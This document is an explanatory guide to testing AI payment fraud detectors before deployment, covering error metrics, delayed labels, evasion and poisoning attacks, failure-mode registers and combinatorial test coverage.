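# Adversarial Inputs and Context-Dependent Errors in AI Fraud Detection, and How to Test for Them Before Deployment

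## How an automated fraud detector decides, and how it errs

Payment fraud detection screens card payments and bank transfers for signs that a criminal is behind them. Banks and payment firms process far more payments than people could inspect, so software does almost all of the screening. A detector is all of this software together, usually a model trained on past payments combined with rules that fraud specialists write by hand. It scores each payment, then accepts it, declines it or refers it to an investigator. It can err by accepting a fraudulent payment (a missed fraud, or false negative) or by declining a legitimate one (a false decline, or false positive).

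Before putting a new detector into service, a bank normally runs it on past payments and computes an average score. A good average can hide serious weaknesses. Fraudsters shape their payments to get past the detector, and whether some payments are fraudulent depends on circumstances the detector does not see. Tests for these weaknesses have to start from how a detector decides and how banks count its errors.

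Fraud is a tiny share of all payments, but the sums are large. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), puts fraud across the European Economic Area (EEA) at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from the year before and about 0.002% of the value of all payments. In the United Kingdom, losses reached £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to UK Finance figures reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal pays with somebody else's card or account, made up £343.5 million. The other £316 million was authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal persuades the account holder to send the money.

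### From request to decision

Suppose a cardholder in Belgium orders headphones for €240 from an online shop at eleven at night. The request reaches the card's issuer as a short record. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, sort the raw fields of such a record into three groups: those that describe the transaction (time, amount, how the terminal read the card, what authentication took place), the card and its holder (country, age, credit limit, expiry date), and the merchant (type of business, country).

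*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the next steps in a system modelled on one that their industrial partner runs routinely. The terminal checks whether the card is active, whether the balance covers the purchase and, if there is a PIN, whether it is right. The system then applies blocking rules, which are if-then statements over the transaction's raw fields. Real blocking rules are secret, but a realistic one would deny any internet payment to an unsecured website. The checks and rules respond within milliseconds, according to *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fraud Detection Handbook*. The rules therefore have to be quick to compute, and they must rarely block a genuine customer.

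The headphones order passes. The software now computes aggregated features, which are inputs drawn from the past payments of a card, customer or merchant: average weekly spending, the number of payments today, the place of the last purchase. An order for €240 is weak evidence of fraud by itself, but it is more suspicious when this customer usually spends €40 and has placed nine other orders since dinner. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* shows how useful such features can be. It describes a decision tree, only two questions deep, trained on one week of real payments. The main fraud pattern the tree found combined two aggregated features, a merchant terminal with a recent record of fraud and a customer with 14 or more payments in the previous 24 hours.

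The raw fields and aggregated features go to the learned model, which returns a score between 0 and 1, typically an estimate of the probability of fraud. A threshold determines which action follows from the score. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes a common arrangement in which further rules use both the score and the fields. One rule might accept any payment that scores below 0.5, and another might decline any payment above a risky amount. A single payment can trigger contradictory rules, so each rule has a priority. Staff can also switch rules on and off at any time. If the headphones order scores 0.6, it may be accepted, declined or referred, depending on which rules are active that evening.

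The order of these steps differs between firms. In the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, every payment that passes the blocking rules goes through and the model runs just afterwards, so a high score can stop the next fraud on the card but not the payment being scored. In *ARMS* the score comes first and can stop the payment, and *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes the same order for retail banking. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) explains why a firm might split detection into two stages. Real-time detection relies mostly on raw fields and errs on the side of letting payments through, to spare genuine customers, while detection after the event can use the customer's history. A tester needs to know which arrangement a firm uses and to test all of it, because a change in the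 score that crosses no threshold has no effect, and a rule may catch a payment that the model passed or accept one that it flagged.

Referred payments go to investigators, who look at the card's recent activity, call the cardholder and record the payment as genuine or fraudulent. They can check only a few alerts a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore define a day's alerts as the *k* payments with the highest scores, where *k* is the number that the investigators can handle. This means the effective threshold depends on that day's payments, so a payment that would draw an alert on a quiet day may not draw one with the same score during a wave of attacks.

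### What kind of model does the scoring

Gradient-boosted trees are long sequences of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well such models withstand attack, describes them as a common choice in working fraud systems. Neural networks pass inputs through layers of weighted sums, with weights learned from examples. Some process a customer's payments in sequence. Graph models treat cards, accounts and merchants as points in a network and payments as the links between them, so an account's score can depend on its neighbours.

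Language models, the technology behind chatbots, read a payment written out as text. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) used them to score payments for fraud. It tested only 8,000 payments from each dataset to keep the computing manageable, which suggests that running such a model on every payment would take a lot of computing. *FAA Framework* (2025) instead used language models to do the investigator's work, and evaluated them on the borderline cases where a conventional detection model was least confident.

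### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. It is simplest to treat every payment the detector flags as declined.

- **Recall** is the share of frauds that the detector catches: frauds caught ÷ all frauds.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent: frauds caught ÷ (frauds caught + false declines).
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of legitimate payments that the detector flags: false declines ÷ all legitimate payments.
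- **Accuracy** is the share of all payments on which the detector is right.

Take 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.2% are fraudulent, and a detector with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |

The detector flags 6,590 payments, of which 1,600 are frauds, so its precision is about 24%. About three in four people whose payments it blocks have done nothing wrong. Its accuracy is 99.46%, but a detector that accepted every payment would catch no fraud and still have a higher accuracy, 99.8%. Accuracy is misleading here because legitimate payments outnumber frauds by about 500 to 1, so it depends almost entirely on how the detector handles legitimate payments.

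The same imbalance explains how a false-positive rate of half a percent can ruin precision. If π is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

When π is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless *f* is smaller still. The example's π of 0.2% is high compared with official figures. The EBA and ECB count 17.06 million fraudulent payments among 111.05 billion made with EEA cards in 2024, or 0.015%. For remote card payments, mostly online shopping, the figure is 0.068%. The detector in the example would have a precision of about 10% at the remote rate and a little over 2% at the overall rate. To reach 24% again at the overall rate, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.04% without losing any recall. The official figures count frauds that went through, so attempted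 fraud is probably a somewhat higher share of the payments a detector screens.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. To compare models without choosing one threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every possible threshold. The area under that curve is the PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1. A model that scored payments at random would get a PR-AUC roughly equal to the fraud rate, 0.002 in the example, so the same value can be poor on one dataset and impressive on another.

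An older alternative, the ROC curve, plots recall against the false-positive rate. Lucas and Jurgovsky point out that its shape does not depend on how rare fraud is, because each axis is a proportion within a single class. The curve can therefore make a detector look better than it is when fraud is rare, since a false-positive rate of 0.5% looks negligible on the plot. PR-AUC has a different drawback, which is that it averages over thresholds no bank would use, including those that would produce far more alerts than investigators could check. Lucas and Jurgovsky therefore also describe precision among the *K* highest-scoring payments, and the area under only the part of the curve where recall is below 0.2. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to count the frauds found within the number of checks that investigators can make.

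### Why the right answers arrive late, or never

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing which payments were fraudulent, and for most payments nobody knows at the time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe two sources of labels. Investigators label the few payments they check each day. The other labels depend on cardholders, who may notice a strange item on a statement weeks later and dispute it. The bank can then reverse the payment (a chargeback). If nobody complains within a set period, such as a month, the system records the payment as genuine by default.

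So a fraud that the detector missed and the cardholder overlooked enters the records as a legitimate payment. The next model learns from it as an example of normal behaviour, and a test on the same records counts accepting it as correct. Suppose the cardholders in the example above never noticed 100 of the 400 missed frauds. The bank would then know of 1,900 frauds and measure a recall of 84%, although the true recall is 80%. The most recent weeks of data are the least reliable, because many disputes have yet to arrive.

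A declined payment, by contrast, never appears on a statement, so the customer has nothing to dispute. Unless the bank asks the customer, or the customer complains, the bank cannot tell whether it stopped a fraud or a legitimate sale. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, payments that the blocking rules deny do not enter the database the model learns from.

The detector also influences which payments are labelled promptly, since investigators mostly check what it flags. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues treat this as a form of sample selection bias because the freshly labelled payments are a skewed sample of those the detector will face. *FAA Framework* describes one partial remedy, checking a random sample of payments, which can reveal kinds of fraud that existing models miss. *Fraud Detection Handbook* mentions another, in which newer systems text cardholders directly about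 very high-scoring payments. This brings in more answers but may reduce customers' trust if the messages come too often.

### Evasion and context-dependent error

Evasion means shaping an input at the time of decision so that the detector accepts a fraud. For example, a thief might have the details of a stolen card whose owner usually spends between €30 and €60. A single order for a €900 phone would stand out, so the thief places several orders of ordinary size instead, and the detector accepts them. Each of those orders is an adversarial transaction, a payment record that someone has altered or designed to cause a wrong decision. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data that the model learns from. They consider evasion the more pressing danger because banks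 do not generally keep their training data online, and a fraudster would have to inject an enormous number of payments to make a difference among the millions that a bank processes.

A context-dependent error is a wrong decision on a payment whose correct label depends on circumstances that the detector has no data on, does not use or misinterprets. For example, a customer whose flight home is cancelled might buy a €700 replacement ticket at three in the morning, in a country where the card has no history. The detector declines the payment because the hour is odd, the country is new and the amount is large. The record is accurate but omits the cancelled flight, which would have changed the decision. Aggregated features are meant to supply some of this context. Lunghi and colleagues trace early work on customer profiles to the idea that the same transaction can be fraudulent or regular, depending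 on the customer's habits. But a profile holds only habits, so it does not capture a one-off event like a cancelled flight.

Evasion involves someone manipulating the input, whereas a context-dependent error can occur without anyone doing so. Testers can find context-dependent errors using past payments, though an average score makes them harder to see. Past payments cannot contain attacks tailored to a detector that no fraudster has yet encountered, so testers have to construct those attacks. Evasion can also become more frequent after release, as fraudsters learn what gets through.

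The two can overlap. In authorised push payment fraud, the real customer logs in with the right password and the usual phone, and sends money to a new payee. The record could look the same if the customer were paying a deposit on a flat. The payment is fraudulent because of a phone call the bank never heard, so detecting it depends on context. If the caller also told the victim to send the money in small amounts, it is evasion too. Such cases are common. The EBA and ECB report that manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023.

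### The public datasets

Banks guard payment records closely, so few researchers have the access that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had to more than 75 million payments from their industrial partner. Lucas and Jurgovsky found no public dataset that reflects the scale and variety of real card payments. Most published experiments on attacks therefore use a few substitute datasets. The figures below, from Zeng and colleagues, describe the four in their benchmark.

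| Dataset | Records | Positive cases | Contents | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | European card payments, September 2013 | Anonymised fields; covers two days |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online card payments | Most fields anonymised; fraud unusually frequent |
| LCLD | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Lending Club loans | Concerns loan default, not payment fraud |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Card payments | Simulated |

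CCFD is real data, and its fraud rate is the closest of the four to that of actual card payments. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released it but had to withhold the original fields for confidentiality. They instead published the output of a principal component analysis, which blends the original fields into new numerical columns. An experimenter can slightly change one of those columns but cannot tell whether the result corresponds to a payment someone could make. The columns also don't show whether a customer was travelling.

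The IEEE-CIS dataset comes from the payments company Vesta and covers card-not-present purchases, those made without the physical card (*Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications*, 2022). Its fraud rate is about fifty times the official EEA rate for remote card payments. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the detector in the worked example would have a precision of 85% on IEEE-CIS, against 10% at the official rate. A business case that relies on precision measured on this dataset will therefore greatly overstate the detector's precision in use.

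Sparkov is the most convenient of the four for studying context because it has readable fields, such as merchant category, coordinates and time of day. But a program generated both the customers' and the fraudsters' behaviour, so a detector that does well on it has learned to recognise fraud as the program simulates it. The dataset's reported size also varies between papers. *SilIF* (2026) reports 1,852,394 payments by 999 simulated customers over two years. The smaller number in the table counts only the public training portion, according to the breakdown in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), and a later test portion holds the remaining 555,719 payments. Fraud is rarer in that later portion, at 0.39%, so two papers that both report results "on Sparkov" may have used data with different fraud rates.

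LCLD records loans rather than payments, and its positive cases are borrowers who failed to repay. Zeng and colleagues include it because its fields follow explicit rules (the monthly instalment is calculated from the loan's terms, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts) and because it separates what a borrower reports from what the lender or a credit bureau records. It is therefore useful for studying how an attacker deals with constraints, but a poor basis for estimating how often a fraudulent payment would get through.

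## Listing the ways a detector can fail

An average score can hide both evasion and context-dependent errors, so a tester needs a list of specific failures to look for. Each item on the list is a failure mode, a specific way the detector can make a wrong decision, with a cause and a consequence. The tester writes a test for each item and then measures how much of the list the tests have exercised. This procedure can be described as "failure-mode coverage testing", but it is not an established standard. Its parts come from reliability engineering, software testing and adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models.

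### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method used here to list failures, comes from reliability engineering. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes it in seven steps. The example here is the part of a card-payment detector that counts each card's recent payments.

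1. List what each part does. This part counts the payments made with a card in the last 24 hours.
2. Ask how each function can fail. The count may be out of date.
3. Describe the effect and rate its severity from 1 to 10. A thief could make a dozen purchases before the count rises. Severity: 8.
4. Find the cause and rate how often the failure occurs. The software refreshes the count only once an hour. Occurrence: 5.
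5. Record any existing control that would reveal the failure, and rate detectability. Staff compare the counts with the payment log once a month. Detectability: 7.
6. Multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number: 8 × 5 × 7 = 280.
7. Choose corrective actions, starting with the highest numbers.

A high detectability rating has to mean that the failure is hard to notice, because otherwise easily noticed failures would rank highest. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a hospital study, defines the scale this way. Rismani and colleagues describe the reverse, a scale from least to most likely to be detected, so a team should write down which direction it uses.

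The occurrence scale also needs adapting. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a medical prediction system and gives the lowest occurrence rating to failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases. Only about 0.015% of EEA card payments are fraudulent, so a fault that let through half of all card fraud would get that rating. A bank should instead rate missed frauds as a share of all frauds, and false declines as a share of legitimate payments.

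How finely to divide the system is a matter of judgement. The same medical paper reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to three: hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. In a payment detector, "improper input" would cover both a blank country code and an out-of-date count, which need different tests. But *Proactive Risk Assessment through Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* warns that analysing every problem could become very long and complex. A reasonable compromise is to split an entry only when its causes need different tests.

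Multiplying the ratings can put failures in the wrong order. For example, if one failure has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detectability of 3, and another has ratings of 4, 5 and 3, both products are 60, although the first failure has the highest possible severity. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that 24 different combinations give 60. The product has no clear meaning because the ratings only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The same small change in a rating can also have very different effects on the product. Severity, occurrence and detectability ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8, but one more point of severity adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second.

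*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that staff at a UK radiotherapy centre rated unnecessary coaching of a patient's breathing 5 for severity and 8 and 10 on the other two scales, a product of 400. They rated overriding a failed check of the radiation dose 9 for severity and 4 and 10 on the others, a product of 360. Ranking by product therefore puts the breathing problem above the dose check, even though it is less severe. A bank can instead rank by severity and use the other ratings to order failures of similar severity. The ratings are still rough, since staff differed by more than five points on at least one rating for 17 of the centre's 34 original failure modes before they met to agree.

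FMEA examines parts one at a time, so it can miss failures in which every part works as designed. Rismani and colleagues compare it with system theoretic process analysis (STPA), which maps how the parts of a system control one another. For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if it were absent, wrong or badly timed. A detector's most important control action is declining a payment. If the system scores payments only after they go through, it declines them too late, however accurate the model is, and an FMEA of the model alone would probably miss this problem.

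### What published lists offer

Several research groups have classified the ways AI systems fail, and a team can borrow entries from their lists. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to payments. It sorts attacks on financial AI into 17 types: six on training, four on the decisions of a deployed model and seven on the surrounding workflow, such as deepfakes that defeat identity checks. Because the survey covers only attacks, it omits errors caused by a blank field, a customer on holiday or a badly chosen threshold. A team that relied on it would test thoroughly for missed fraud but do very little testing for false declines.

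*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), an older list from a joint Microsoft and Harvard project, includes accidents. It names 11 intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and six unintentional ones. Two of the unintentional failures apply directly to payments: unrealistic test conditions and a change in conditions after training. Two others concern reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and the examples of corrupted input are foggy or noisy images. A tester relying on this list would miss late fraud labels and miscalculated features. The division between intentional and unintentional failures is also hard to apply to payments. When a missed fraud enters the training data as a legitimate payment, a criminal has caused the error, perhaps without intending to corrupt the model.

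In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe 15 failure modes of business systems built on language models, including invented facts, misuse of tools and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). These are relevant if a bank uses a language model to investigate alerts. Few apply to gradient-boosted trees, and the list doesn't cover aggregated features or thresholds. Their advice to choose tests by category of failure is more useful for a payment team, since a test suited to one category can be useless for another.

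*The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) is written for auditors and classifies fraud that involves AI, including fraud by the organisation that runs the system. Its five categories range from manipulated training data to "ethics washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims of responsible practice. A payment team could use them to add an entry missing from the technical lists: staff might select a flattering sample of payments to show an auditor. The categories are little help with ordinary faults such as an out-of-date count.

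None of the four published lists includes contradictory rules or an investigators' queue that is too long. Those failures arise outside the learned model, so a team should start its own list from the parts of its detector, then check the published ones for anything it missed.

### Poisoned training data

Three of the four lists include poisoning of the training data, which can have a large effect. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues report an experiment on insurance claims in which reversing 5% of the labels cut fraud recall from 88% to 47%. But the attacker in that experiment could change the labels, and a bank assigns its own. Lunghi and colleagues rank poisoning below evasion because attackers have limited access to training data and the volume of payments is large.

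*Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, tests an attack that requires no access to the training data. The simulated attacker observes victims' spending and uses a substitute model to choose fraudulent transfers that the bank's detector will probably accept. The bank stores each accepted transfer as legitimate. The detector learns from these examples at its next retraining, and the attacker then tries larger amounts.

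The experiment used real transfers from an Italian bank, plus synthetic frauds, and the attacker had 30 victims. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge of it, the detector caught between 55% and 91% of the attacks, but often late, and average losses still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342.

These results weaken the objection from Lunghi and colleagues, because the attacker only has to get frauds accepted and change how the model treats a few victims. The amounts are less certain, because the experiment makes assumptions that favour the attacker. It gives the attacker a set of real bank transfers, which Paladini and colleagues concede is difficult to obtain. It also protects victims only when the detector flags a fraud, and assumes that nobody notices the missing money and complains, even though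 some attacks last a couple of months. In practice, a complaint could correct the label and end the attack.

Slow poisoning is easy to overlook in a short test. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues describe a simulation on artificial data in which an attacker added a few malicious records in each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.73% at round 10 and 30% at round 15, so a test that stopped at round 10 would have found almost nothing. Banks also can't assume that existing defences will stop it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) found that current defences protect poorly against inconspicuous poisoning, although it studied regression models, which predict quantities, rather than fraud detectors.

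### Entries from incidents, staff, research and law

Many of the entries should come from the bank's own experience. Reviews of past incidents identify causes, such as a software update that emptied a field. Confirmed fraud cases show what the previous detector accepted. Investigators can add the honest customers who keep appearing in their queue, and customer complaints reveal false declines that would otherwise go unnoticed.

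Attack papers suggest methods that the bank has not yet encountered, but *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) found only a handful of studies of adversarial machine learning in card fraud. The two main ones attack the same detection system, BankSealer, and assume that fraudsters can see a customer's past transactions. A register entry based on such a paper should state that assumption, because a thief who bought a card number online may know nothing about its owner's habits.

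Legal duties add failures that a model developer might ignore. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, explains that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test the resilience of their technology, including AI. UK rules require firms to set a limit on disruption to each important service and to stay within it under "severe but plausible" conditions. Shelby's main concern is silent degradation, in which a model keeps responding on time while its answers get worse. Firms usually think of disruption as an outage, but a limit measured in hours of downtime would miss this kind of failure. Shelby therefore recommends deciding in advance what level of error counts as a failure of the service.

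### A worked failure register

The register below is for an invented card issuer. Its detector uses gradient-boosted trees, retrained monthly, to score each payment before approval. It declines payments that score above 0.9 and refers those between 0.6 and 0.9 to investigators, who can check 300 a day. Hand-written rules can override the score. The test oracle is the rule that determines the correct decision for a test case. The numbers in brackets are illustrative severity ratings.

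| Part | Failure mode and cause | Consequence (severity) | Test | Test oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing data | A payment processor leaves the merchant's country blank, and the software fills in the customer's own country | Foreign frauds look domestic and pass (6) | Blank the field in past frauds whose country is on record | The decision with the true country; a blank must never make the decision more lenient |
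| 2. Missing data | A new customer has no history, so average spending defaults to zero | The detector declines ordinary first purchases (4) | Replay confirmed genuine payments from customers' first week | All are genuine, so the share declined must stay below a set limit |
| 3. Feature computation | The count of payments in the last 24 hours refreshes only once an hour | A thief makes many purchases before the count rises (8) | Send ten payments in ten minutes from an unused test card | Before the tenth payment, the count must be nine |
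| 4. Feature computation | The training data holds amounts in euros, but the live software passes on the original currency | A ¥20,000 purchase looks like €20,000, and the detector declines it (6) | Run the training and live software on the same payments | Both must produce the same inputs |
| 5. Training labels | The bank retrains before recent disputes arrive | The model learns a new kind of fraud as normal behaviour (7) | Train one model on the labels available at the time and another on the final labels | Final labels; the gap in recall on recent fraud must stay below a set limit |
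| 6. Training labels (deliberate contamination) | A thief's small frauds pass and enter the training data as legitimate | The detector accepts larger and larger thefts from the same accounts (9) | In an offline copy, add simulated missed frauds before each of 15 retrainings, then score larger ones | The testers created the frauds, so they know the labels; recall must not fall |
| 7. Model (evasion) | The model relies heavily on the amount, and a thief keeps each order close to the owner's usual spending | The detector accepts the orders (7) | Alter confirmed frauds in ways open to a real thief | The altered payment is still a fraud, so the detector must decline or refer it |
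| 8. Model (context) | The detector has no data on cancelled flights | It declines a stranded customer's new ticket (5) | Replay unusual payments abroad that cardholders later confirmed | The cardholder's confirmation; the detector must accept or refer |
| 9. Model (drift) | Customers' habits change after training | Decisions get worse while the service appears normal (8) | Train on data up to a chosen month, then test on each later month | Final labels; recall must stay above a set minimum |
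| 10. Threshold | Retraining shifts the scores, but the threshold stays at 0.9 | False declines or missed frauds jump overnight (8) | Run the old and new models on the same week | Final labels; both error rates must stay within set limits |
| 11. Threshold and capacity | A wave of fraud produces more than 300 referrals in a day | The system accepts the remainder unchecked (8) | Replay a day with ten times the usual fraud | The bank's written policy for excess referrals |
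| 12. Rules | A rule that accepts trusted merchants outranks one that declines high scores | Frauds at those merchants pass (6) | Build a payment that triggers each contradictory pair of rules | The decision that fraud specialists wrote down for each pair before the test |
| 13. Human review | The case form defaults to "genuine" when a cardholder does not answer the phone | The fraud passes and gets the wrong label (5) | Put closed cases with known outcomes into the queue, some with unanswered calls | The known outcome; an unanswered call must leave the case open |
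| 14. Feedback | The bank never finds out which declined payments were genuine | The model repeats the same false declines after every retraining (5) | Ask a random sample of declined customers whether they made the payment, then score those payments with the new model | The customers' answers, after an identity check |
| 15. Whole system | The model responds too slowly, and the system accepts payments by default | Frauds pass until someone fixes the fault (9) | Delay the model's response in a test environment | The bank's written fallback policy, such as declining large payments |

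These oracles vary in reliability. Anyone can calculate the correct count in entry 3. In entry 8 only the cardholder knows the answer, and in entry 14 a customer may misremember or lie. Several entries depend on a limit. The bank has to set it before the test, because a team that sees the result first can choose a limit the detector meets.

The test for entry 12 cannot use the written order of priority among the rules as its oracle, because that order is the fault under test. A detector that followed the order perfectly would pass the test while accepting the frauds.

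### Finding what the list lacks

A team may learn from an incident that its register is missing a failure, but it can never prove that the register is complete. Badagi and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an AI system's failures in advance, because some depend on inputs that its designers never anticipated. Criminals also change their methods in response to a fraud detector, which makes its failures harder to predict.

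Hospital studies give some idea of how much a careful list can miss. Shebl and colleagues compared 22 reported incidents with two hospital teams' FMEA lists for the use of two antibiotics. Nine incidents matched no entry, and seven of those were omitted doses. The sample is small, but an omitted dose is a fairly obvious failure to list. The teams' estimates of how often failures occurred also bore little relation to how often staff reported them.

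In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), two groups of five analysed the same clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. One group used a version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other answered structured "what if" questions and listed 61. Only 16 of the 72 had a full match on the other list, and another 14 had a partial match. None of the 12 most serious risks on the FMEA list had a full match. The choice of method does not explain all of this disagreement, because AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety site, summarises a study in which separate groups used FMEA on the same process and reached different conclusions.

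The overlap between two lists allows a rough estimate of how many risks exist in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the number of animals that turn up in two separate samples. If the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ entries, with *m* in common, the estimate is

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

If each partial match counts as half, the clinic lists shared about 23 risks, so *N* is about 62 × 73 / 24 − 1, or 188. Potts and colleagues calculate 190. Together the lists contained about 110 different risks, which would leave roughly 80 that neither group found.

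The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, but both groups are likely to notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Both groups also worked from the same diagram, which covered only processes under the clinic's direct control. Earlier incident reviews and interviews had indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, and the two lists left out most of these. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the format.

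A bank can run the same exercise by asking investigators and model developers to write separate lists of failures before seeing each other's. If the lists barely overlap, many failures are probably still missing from both. The diagram they work from should include the detector, the processors that supply its data, and the department that handles disputes. They should put concerns that fit no part of the diagram on a separate list for later review.

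Staff should also compare every new incident with the register. If an incident fits no entry, they should add one and search for similar failures elsewhere in the detector. If the share of unmatched incidents rises, the register is becoming outdated. A low share is weaker evidence that the register is up to date, because a fraud that nobody notices never becomes an incident. Random checks of accepted payments can find some of these frauds.

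## Measuring how much the tests cover

A bank that reports "90% coverage" may mean that its tests cover 90% of the entries in the failure register, that they include 90% of possible combinations of conditions, or that they catch 90% of the faults a tester planted. The same tests can score very differently on these three measures. One team might have a test for every register entry but never try an online payment by a new customer at night. Another might try every such combination but fail to notice that the software has stopped updating a count.

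### Entries in the register

Suppose the invented card issuer adds five entries to its failure register, bringing it to 20 entries with a total severity of 120. Staff have run tests for 17 of them, so coverage is 17 ÷ 20 = 85%. The three untested entries are slow poisoning of the training data, the system accepting payments by default when the model is slow, and one of the new entries. Each has a severity of 9, so they account for 27 of the 120 points. Weighted by severity, coverage is (120 − 27) ÷ 120 = 77.5%.

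Severe failures are often the hardest to test. The test for slow poisoning needs 15 retrainings, while the test for an out-of-date count takes ten minutes, so a team can raise a simple count of tested entries fastest by doing the easy tests first. Staff can also inflate the count by splitting one tested entry into four, which raises coverage from 17 of 20 entries (85%) to 20 of 23 (87%) without any new tests.

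The weighted figure is also flawed, because it adds up ratings that rank failures without measuring how much worse one is than another. Both percentages also count a test as coverage whether the detector passed or failed it. A manager will learn more from the names of the three untested entries than from either percentage.

### Combinations of conditions

The register contains only failures that somebody thought of. To look beyond it, a tester can list the conditions under which payments occur and check which combinations the tests include. Software testers call the conditions factors, and divide each into a few values. The issuer might choose these five:

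- channel: contactless, chip and PIN, or online
- amount: up to €50, €50–200, €200–1,000, or over €1,000
- customer: new (under a month), recent (up to a year), or established
- merchant's country: home or abroad
- time: day, evening or night

There are 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 full combinations. Testing all of them is possible here, but each added factor multiplies the number. Covering every pair of values, such as "online" with "night", requires fewer tests. Channel and amount form 12 pairs, channel and customer form 9, and the ten pairings of factors give 89 pairs of values in all.

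Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the general measure. For a set of tests or data *D*, *t*-way coverage is

coverage = (valid combinations of *t* values that appear in *D*) / (all valid combinations of *t* values).

A covering array is a set of tests with 100% *t*-way coverage. For pairs, the issuer needs at least 12 tests, because amount and customer alone form 12 pairs and each test can contain only one of them. Twelve are also enough:

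| Test | Amount | Channel | Customer | Time | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to €50 | Contactless | New | Day | Home |
| 2 | Up to €50 | Chip and PIN | Recent | Evening | Abroad |
| 3 | Up to €50 | Online | Established | Night | Home |
| 4 | €50–200 | Contactless | Recent | Night | Abroad |
| 5 | €50–200 | Chip and PIN | Established | Day | Home |
| 6 | €50–200 | Online | New | Evening | Abroad |
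| 7 | €200–1,000 | Contactless | Established | Evening | Home |
| 8 | €200–1,000 | Chip and PIN | New | Night | Abroad |
| 9 | €200–1,000 | Online | Recent | Day | Home |
| 10 | Over €1,000 | Contactless | Established | Day | Abroad |
| 11 | Over €1,000 | Chip and PIN | New | Evening | Home |
| 12 | Over €1,000 | Online | Recent | Night | Home |

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings, but six tests can cover every pair (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*). Studies of faults in ordinary software are the reason for settling for pairs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarises these studies as showing that tests of all pairs could detect over 70% of the faults, tests of all triples about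 90%, and tests of all six-way combinations nearly all.

The 12 tests cover every pair but include under 6% of the full combinations. Each test contains ten triples, so together they include at most 120 of the 261 possible triples, or 46%.

For each row of the table, the tester has to find or build a matching payment and know whether it is fraudulent. A detector can miss fraud or flag legitimate payments, so the issuer should treat "fraudulent or legitimate" as a sixth factor, which raises the number of pairs from 89 to 119. Otherwise, a single legitimate payment would be enough to mark "online at night" as covered, even if the tests included no fraudulent online payments at night.

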